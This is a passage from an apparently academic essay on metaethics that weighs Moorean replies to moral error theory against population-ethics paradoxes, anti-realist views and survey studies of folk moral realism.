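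Sceptics therefore have much better evidence from the effects of wording and order than from disgust. Emotion may still influence moral judgment even though the disgust experiments failed. Distress at a child's screams, unlike disgust at a bad smell, is a response to the torture itself, and Olson's explanation of why torture seems wrong relies on that kind of distress. Even if the original disgust results had held up, they would have shown mainly that disgust makes people condemn actions more severely, not that torture seems wrong only to people who are disgusted by something else.

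### Inconsistent intuitions about populations

One person's intuitions can also conflict when nothing about the wording changes. Population ethics, which compares groups of different sizes and levels of welfare, is full of examples. The best known is Derek Parfit's mere-addition paradox. Suppose that each person's welfare can be given a number, and that a life with a welfare of 1 or 2 is only just worth living. Compare three populations:

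| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | The same 10 people at 100, and 990 more at 1 | 1,990 | 1.99 |
| C | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Many people find all of these claims plausible:

1. B is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living.
2. C is not worse than B, because it has more welfare in total and on average, and shares it equally.
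3. If C is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A, then C is not worse than A.
4. C is worse than A, because ten excellent lives are better than a thousand that are barely worth living.

The first three claims entail that C is not worse than A, which contradicts the fourth. At least one of the four must be false, however obvious each seems.

Philosophers have questioned this paradox's assumptions, and some find the fourth claim less compelling on reflection. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved similar results from weaker assumptions. One of his theorems shows that five conditions cannot all be true. The simplest is that if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one whose members are better off is better, other things being equal. The other four are more complicated, but many philosophers find them almost as hard to deny.

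### Cowie's argument for error theory

Cowie (2020), in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, uses Arrhenius's theorem to argue that there may be no moral truths at all:

1. If Arrhenius's conditions are not all true, no moral claims are true.
2. They are not all true, because they are inconsistent.
3. So no moral claims are true.

The first premise needs the most defence, since a false claim about populations does not usually make every other moral claim false. Cowie rejects two ways of defending it. One is that if people can be wrong about something so obvious, they have no moral knowledge. This would support scepticism about moral knowledge but not error theory. The other is that Arrhenius's conditions explain all other moral truths. Cowie thinks this is implausible, and that even if ordinary moral thought were committed to it, people should revise their moral thinking rather than abandon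 it.

Cowie prefers to say that the conditions are conceptual truths, meaning that the concept of goodness guarantees them, as the concept of a square guarantees that squares have four sides. If the concept guarantees claims that contradict one another, nothing can fit it, just as nothing can be a round square. Cowie borrows the idea of conceptual truths from Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, who use it to defend morality. They think some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, such as the claim that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure.

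Critics of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau object that nobody can prove that something exists by examining a concept. The concept of God may guarantee that God is benevolent if he exists, but not that he exists. Similarly, the concept of wrongness may guarantee only that *if* anything is wrong, torturing the innocent is. Cowie can accept this objection and still conclude that nothing is good, provided the concept of goodness guarantees that inconsistent claims would be true if anything were good.

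This argument is harder for a Moorean to answer than Mackie's or Olson's. Arrhenius's conditions are moral intuitions like her own, so she cannot dismiss them as obscure metaphysical principles that nobody would believe without studying philosophy. If she trusts intuitions because of how obvious they are, she has to give these some weight too. She also cannot easily switch to a premise about reasons for belief, such as Sampson's premise about toast, because inconsistencies in morality need not extend to those reasons.

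The theorem also limits how much confidence obviousness can justify. Arrhenius's five conditions cannot all be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 4, an average of 0.8. A person who gave each condition a probability of 0.99 has to become less confident of at least one. If the wrongness of torture seems no more obvious to her than these conditions, she has some reason to wonder whether 0.99 is too high for it as well.

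### Dropping one intuition

The natural reply is that people who discover an inconsistency should give up one claim, not all of them. When a principle of early set theory led to contradictions, mathematicians gave up the principle and kept arithmetic. A Moorean could likewise give up one of Arrhenius's more complicated conditions and keep believing that torture is wrong. Huemer's advice on weighing intuitions supports this choice, since he thinks intuitions with simpler contents are less prone to error.

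Cowie answers that complexity is partly a matter of wording, since anyone could restate a simple claim about killing innocent people as a long formula about groups, actions and strengths of desire. This is true, but it does not make the two kinds of intuition equally trustworthy. People can understand what is wrong with torturing a child without the formula, whereas several of Arrhenius's conditions require them to compare populations of any size at several levels of welfare. Few people can picture such populations clearly. This objection does not apply to the simplest condition, but a Moorean can keep that one and reject another.

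Cowie also says that each of the conditions is extremely difficult to deny, and he is not sure that denying one would be less counter-intuitive than accepting error theory. An error theorist can still say that *if* anything were good, a population in which everyone is better off would be better, whereas someone who thinks that some things are good but rejects this condition cannot.

This comparison understates how much error theorists have to give up. Everyone has to accept that the five conditions are not all true. Error theorists also have to deny that any population is better than any other and that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. They keep only conditional claims about what would be good or wrong if anything were. A Moorean who rejects one condition can keep the other four and nearly all of her other moral beliefs. She does not have to know which condition is false, just as a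 person can know that cars move without knowing which of Zeno's premises is false.

Cowie considers two further ways of avoiding error theory. The first accepts several consistent sets of claims, each leaving out a different condition, and treats none as uniquely correct. He objects that every set would still reject something that seems undeniable. The second replaces the concept of goodness with a similar but consistent one. This would concede that nothing is good in the original sense, although people might manage well enough with the new concept. Cowie finds this approach unsatisfactory but admits that it is hard to say why.

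A Moorean needs either proposal only if the conditions are conceptual truths, and she can use the shift against that claim. It is a disputed theory about concepts, not a moral intuition, and Cowie says he is not sure of it. He also acknowledges that the argument may show only that nothing is good or bad, and that extending it to right and wrong needs more work. If torture is wrong, then either the conditions are not all conceptual truths or the problem with goodness does not extend to wrongness. The Moorean can find the wrongness of torture more credible than Cowie's first premise while admitting that at least one of her intuitions about populations is false.

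## Deciding what a successful shift shows

Suppose a Moorean has weighed the premises, answered the debunkers and kept her claim that torturing a child for fun is wrong. It follows that at least one moral claim is true, so error theory is false, but little else follows. She has not shown whether eating meat is wrong, or whether torture is wrong because it hurts the child or because it violates the child's rights. She has also not shown that its wrongness is stance-independent. Moral realism here means the view that some moral truths are stance-independent, and many of its opponents agree that torture is wrong.

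### Anti-realists who agree that torture is wrong

Constructivists, who tie moral truth to people's attitudes or reasoning, can accept that torture is wrong. Finlay attributes a similar view to Hilary Putnam and Christine Korsgaard and illustrates it with musical chairs. A player is the winner because she is the last one sitting in a properly played game. No one could check the result against some independent way of finding out who won. On this view, a claim about torture is true because people would reach it by reasoning properly about what to do.

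Relativists think that moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a society or a person. A relativist whose society condemns torture can sincerely say that torture is wrong.

Quasi-realists start from the non-cognitivist idea that moral claims express attitudes, but think people can still call such claims true. Finlay discusses a view of this kind from Mark Timmons, who holds that calling a moral claim true is a way of endorsing it from a morally engaged perspective. Timmons thinks moral claims are neither true nor false from a detached perspective, which takes no moral side. But anyone who condemns torture is already morally engaged, so Timmons can say as firmly as any realist that torture is wrong.

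Fuqua accepts that ethical Mooreanism does not establish moral realism. He leans towards realism, but he says that most views that allow for moral knowledge are compatible with his position, and that realists must defend their view on other grounds. He excludes theories that preserve moral knowledge only by changing what that knowledge is about. On one theory that A. J. Ayer described, "murder is wrong" means "I disapprove of murder". Fuqua compares this to saying "I have hands" and meaning only that one seems to have them. Knowing what one disapproves of does not answer the moral sceptic, just as knowing that one seems to have hands does not answer the sceptic about the external world.

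Constructivists accept the Moorean premise, so the shift does not show that they too change the subject. A realist might still say that they do, and may be right.

### The stronger shift

Realists who want to exclude these rivals can use a stronger premise. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a post on an online forum about reasoning, argues for moral realism partly from the claim that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if everyone thought otherwise. As a Moorean shift, the argument runs:

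1. If moral truth depends on what people think, torturing a child for fun would not be wrong if everyone approved of it.
2. Torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.
3. So moral truth does not depend on what people think.

This argument works well against a relativist who judges each society by its own standards. Other anti-realists can accept the second premise and reject the first. If people called a dog's tail a leg, dogs would still have four legs, because we describe the imagined case with our word "leg", not theirs. A different kind of relativist can similarly say that "wrong" means "forbidden by the standards my society actually has". Those standards forbid torture everywhere, including in an imagined society that approves of it.

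A constructivist can say that the people in the imagined society have reasoned badly, perhaps because they have never thought about what the child feels. A quasi-realist can treat the stronger premise as another moral judgment. She hates the thought of a world in which everyone enjoys cruelty, and she expresses this by saying that cruelty would be wrong there too.

| View | Is torture wrong? | Would it be wrong if everyone approved? |
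|---|---|---|
| Error theory | No | No |
| Relativism that judges each society by its own standards | Yes, where people condemn it | No |
| Relativism that judges every case by the speaker's actual standards | Yes, if those standards condemn it | Yes, if those standards condemn it |
| Constructivism | Yes, if proper reasoning condemns it | Yes, if proper reasoning condemns it |
| Quasi-realism | Yes, as a moral judgment | Yes, as a moral judgment |
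| Moral realism | Yes | Yes |

The post also gives the example of dinosaurs that died in agony when others tore their throats out, long before anyone had moral beliefs. It seems obvious that this was bad. Anti-realists have similar replies. We can judge the distant past by our own standards. The dying dinosaur also minded its pain, so someone who thinks badness depends on the sufferer's attitudes can agree that the pain was bad.

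A realist also needs a claim about what makes torture wrong. Against the relativist, she can say that torture would be wrong even if the speaker's actual standards turned out to permit it. Against the constructivist, she can imagine a torturer whose values are perfectly consistent, who knows exactly how much his victim suffers, and who still approves of the torture. Some constructivists have to say that he makes no moral mistake, which is hard to accept. Others think that proper reasoning would lead anyone to condemn torture, so they deny that such a torturer is possible.

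Such additions do not exclude the quasi-realist, who can treat them all as moral judgments. If the realist says that the wrongness does not depend on anyone's attitudes, the quasi-realist agrees that the child's agony makes torture wrong and that the torturer's approval is irrelevant. Finlay describes the remaining disagreement as one about the detached perspective, from which realists think moral claims are still true. He also notes that as anti-realists adopt more of the realist's language, it becomes harder to say how the two views differ.

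The realist therefore needs roughly the premise that torture is wrong, and that this fact does not consist in anyone's actual or ideal attitudes and holds even from a morally detached perspective. This premise is much less obvious than the claim that torture is wrong, and it cannot be more probable, because it entails that claim. If someone gives the wrongness of torture a probability of 0.99, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rest is true if torture is wrong, she should give the whole premise a probability of about 0.69. The premise also faces more informed opposition. In the PhilPapers survey, constructivism and expressivism each had more support than error theory. Street's evolutionary argument also threatens this premise, but a Moorean with the plain premise can ignore it because it is directed only at stance-independent truths.

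### Whether wrongness seems stance-independent

A realist may reply that people do not have to infer stance-independence, because it is part of how morality seems to them. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, calls this one of the most prominent arguments for moral realism. In outline:

1. Ordinary people experience morality as stance-independent.
2. People have prima facie reason to believe that things are as they experience them.
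3. So people have prima facie reason to believe that morality is stance-independent.

Phenomenal conservatism supports the second premise. Lennon's *How Morality Seems* (2016) defends the first by appealing to cognitive phenomenology, the idea that there is something it is like to think a thought, as there is something it is like to smell coffee. Someone who has learned Spanish may hear exactly the same sounds in a sentence as she did before, but now she understands them, and her experience seems to have changed.

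Lennon's moral example is Rachel, a student who decides that giving up meat would be good for her and writes herself a note: "I should not eat meat." Later she comes to think that eating meat is morally wrong, and rereads the note. Lennon thinks that the thought will feel different even if no new images or emotions come with it. He cites the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who says that moral commitments often involve a feeling of "homing in on an objective matter of fact". Lennon extends phenomenal conservatism to cover this feeling, so that Rachel has some justification for believing both that eating meat is wrong and that its wrongness is objective.

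Even if Rachel's thought feels different, she may not be feeling that its truth is stance-independent. The main change is that the demand no longer depends on her interests. Legal duties do not depend on a person's interests either. A driver knows she has to stop at a red light whether or not she wants to, but she does not think she would have to if nobody had made traffic laws. Independence from one person's desires is much weaker than independence from everyone's attitudes, and it is not clear that Rachel can tell them apart by introspection.

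Lennon also thinks that the feeling of objectivity belongs to the content of moral thoughts, so Rachel would have it even if she were only wondering whether to eat meat. But wondering whether Zeus is angry, which is also a supposedly objective matter, gives a person no reason to believe in Zeus. Mackie agreed that people think of morality as objective, and he used this as a premise in his argument against objective morality. The feeling can support moral realism only if it also seems *true* to Rachel that there is something objectively wrong with eating meat.

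It is doubtful that such a theoretical claim could be part of an ordinary appearance. A ripe tomato looks red, but its redness does not look either dependent on human vision or independent of it. Philosophers disagree about which it is, and they cannot settle the question by examining tomatoes more closely. Similarly, torture may seem wrong without its wrongness seeming to depend on anyone's attitudes, but that is different from its wrongness seeming *not* to depend on them.

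Perhaps people can learn to have the more theoretical appearance. A principle of set theory can seem true to someone who has studied sets. Similarly, a philosopher who understands stance-independence may find it obvious that torture is stance-independently wrong. Phenomenal conservatives should allow that this appearance gives her some justification. But the shift then no longer starts from an ordinary conviction, which was supposed to be its advantage over the sceptic's argument.

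Some realists argue from moral reasoning instead. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* observes that people who ask whether abortion is wrong are trying to discover the answer, which would make no sense if the answer were whatever they said it was. This is a good objection to very simple subjectivism, but it does not show that the answer is stance-independent. A judge also tries to discover what the law requires, even though people made the law.

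### What surveys have found

Psychologists have studied whether people without philosophical training regard morality as objective. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and matters of taste. The students said how strongly they agreed with each one and whether it was true, false or an opinion. They then learned that someone else disagreed with them about five of the statements, two of which were ethical. For each of the five, they said whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was mistaken.

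A response scored 3 if the student had called the statement true or false and thought that the other person was mistaken. It scored 1 if she had called it an opinion and thought that neither of them need be mistaken, and 2 if her answers were mixed. In a second experiment, 76 people said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement, instead of choosing between "true", "false" and "opinion". The average scores were:

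| Type of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On average, people treated ethics almost like plain fact, but their answers varied greatly with the issue. In the first experiment, 68 per cent of the students classed the statement that opening fire on a crowd is bad as true. Only 2 per cent did so for the statement that early abortion is permissible, though students on the whole leaned towards agreeing with it. They agreed very strongly that deliberate racial discrimination is wrong, yet 46 per cent called this an opinion. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight ethical statements in the same category. Pölzler argues that the early studies, properly interpreted, suggest that most people are pluralists, who think some moral issues are objective and others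 are not.

In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), Beebe and Sackris report two further studies in which they asked people whether both sides of a moral disagreement could be correct or at least one must be mistaken. People again treated ethical claims as almost as objective as claims about physical fact, and as more objective than claims about taste. Beebe and Sackris also found the age difference that Fuqua cites, with younger people less inclined to treat ethics as objective.

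However, a relativist can also think one side is mistaken if both people belong to the same society and one has misjudged its standards. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) therefore added follow-up questions about people from different cultures. They recruited 172 people online and at an American college, explained the difference between moral claims and claims about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants had understood. They excluded 55, mainly for inattention, rushing or poor comprehension, leaving 117. Participants chose between theories of morality and between metaphors for moral facts, such as "discovered" and "cultural inventions". They also judged disagreements about ten particular claims, for example that men who violently punish their children are cruel.

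The results were very different from those of earlier studies. Participants' answers were anti-realist in 77 per cent of cases on the abstract tasks and 89 per cent on the particular claims. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist and none was consistently realist. When Pölzler and Wright rescored the disagreements about particular claims without the follow-up questions, as earlier researchers would have done, the share of realist answers rose from 11 to 40 per cent. They conclude that the argument from moral experience may rest on false factual claims, and that if ordinary intuitions create any presumption, it favours anti-realism.

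These results count much less against the plain claim that torture is wrong. Error theory received only 4 per cent of the abstract answers and 9 per cent of the answers about particular claims. Cultural relativism and individual subjectivism, on which moral claims can be true, were far more popular. The ten claims also included nothing as extreme as murder or rape, let alone torturing a child for fun, and Pölzler and Wright accept that this may partly explain why so few answers were realist. The claim closest to torture, about violent fathers, received the highest share of realist answers, 28 per cent. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, report high rates of objectivism about harmful actions after changing the experiment's design, including by varying whether an alien who disagreed could understand the harmful action.

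### Whether participants understood the questions

Beebe (2015), in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics*, argues that Goodwin and Darley's questions do not clearly concern objectivity. An opinion can be true, so someone can call a moral claim an opinion without denying that there is a fact about it. Someone who says that a person who disagrees with her is "surely mistaken" may only be reporting how confident she is that robbery is wrong, and a quasi-realist could give the same answer.

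In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) looked at how participants had understood the questions. Goodwin and Darley had asked people to explain why the other person might disagree, and had excluded 7 of 102 responses as misunderstandings. Bush and Moss classified 100 of these explanations and found that only 41 per cent clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes. Another 44 per cent gave some other explanation, such as that the other person was imagining a bank robbery in extreme circumstances, and 15 per cent were unclear.

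They also cite a study in which 45 per cent of Americans said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his twenty-first birthday could both be correct. Hardly anyone is a relativist about facts like this, so many of these people probably meant that either person *might* be right, since nobody knows. In their own survey, Bush and Moss asked 57 people what it means to say that moral truth is objective. One researcher judged that three people gave the intended meaning, and the other judged that nobody did. About 40 per cent of the answers described something closer to relativism.

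Pölzler and Wright used explanations and tests to try to avoid such problems, and most of their participants did well on most of the tests. But only 35 per cent of the students correctly sorted all 14 sentences into moral claims and claims about morality at the first attempt. Bush and Moss add that training people changes what a study measures, since the results may show what people would think if they began to study philosophy, not what they already think. Pölzler and Wright had already replied to a similar complaint that realists might make, arguing that without training there may be no definite intuitions to measure.

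Even people who understand a question may use their answer to communicate something else. Moss and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who call a moral issue objective or relative may be signalling how willing they are to tolerate disagreement about it. If so, someone who says that only one side can be right about torture may mainly be expressing how unacceptable she finds the other side.

### What the surveys mean for one person's justification

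According to phenomenal conservatism, a person's justification depends on how things seem to her, not on how they seem to most people. If she understands stance-independence and it seems to her that torture is stance-independently wrong, she has some justification for believing it, even if nobody in Pölzler and Wright's study would agree. If it does not seem so to her, learning that it seems so to many other people does not give her that appearance. At most, their reports are evidence that she may be missing something.

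The surveys can still give her a defeater. Bush and Moss's results give her reason to check what seems true to her, because it is evidently easy to mistake a strong moral judgment for a judgment about the nature of morality. She can ask whether a constructivist or a quasi-realist would also accept the claim she finds obvious. If so, the claim's obviousness does not support moral realism.

The surveys matter more to someone who argues from the experience of ordinary people. The realist David Brink says that his appeal to common sense is about what moral thought and practice presuppose, not about how people would answer an opinion poll. The distinction is reasonable, but a realist who makes it has to show that moral practice presupposes stance-independence, and can no longer just report that morality seems that way to everyone.

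### When only one side has the appearance

*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* addresses its argument to people who, according to the post, largely reject moral realism. The argument relies on a cautious version of phenomenal conservatism, on which a claim has some support if it seems true to competent people after careful reflection. The post cites a small Twitter poll, in which 82.6 per cent of respondents agreed with the stronger claim about torture, as evidence that the claim is widely appealing.

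The post's main explanation for why a minority do not find the claim intuitive is that many of them are confused about what moral claims mean. It compares them to people who doubt quantum mechanics because they do not understand it. It also says that anti-realists tend to hold other implausible views and give moral intuitions too little weight.

A critic who lacks the appearance can reply that the people who report it may be the ones who are confused. The poll did not separate people who think that moral truth is stance-independent from people who were condemning torture in an imagined society, and Bush and Moss's findings suggest that many respondents would not have noticed the difference. Quasi-realists could have voted with the majority. The critic may also find the realist's other views implausible, and someone who lacks an intuition is not mistaken to give it little weight.

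Explaining the terms more carefully may settle the disagreement. The realist may find that only the moral judgment was obvious to her, or the critic may find that he has the appearance after all. If neither happens, then under phenomenal conservatism the realist has some justification that the critic lacks. The disagreement gives her some reason for doubt, but perhaps less than Louise gives Thelma, since Louise has an opposing intuition about eating meat and the critic may have none.

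Realists might compare the critic to a colour-blind person, but they cannot prove that they see stance-independence in the way that people with normal vision can prove to him that they see a difference in colour. People with normal vision can separately sort the same cards into the same piles. Sorting acts into right and wrong would not give realists a similar proof, because a constructivist or a quasi-realist may sort every act exactly as they do. The plain claim about torture raises less of this difficulty, since torture seems wrong even to the error theorists Sampson has met.
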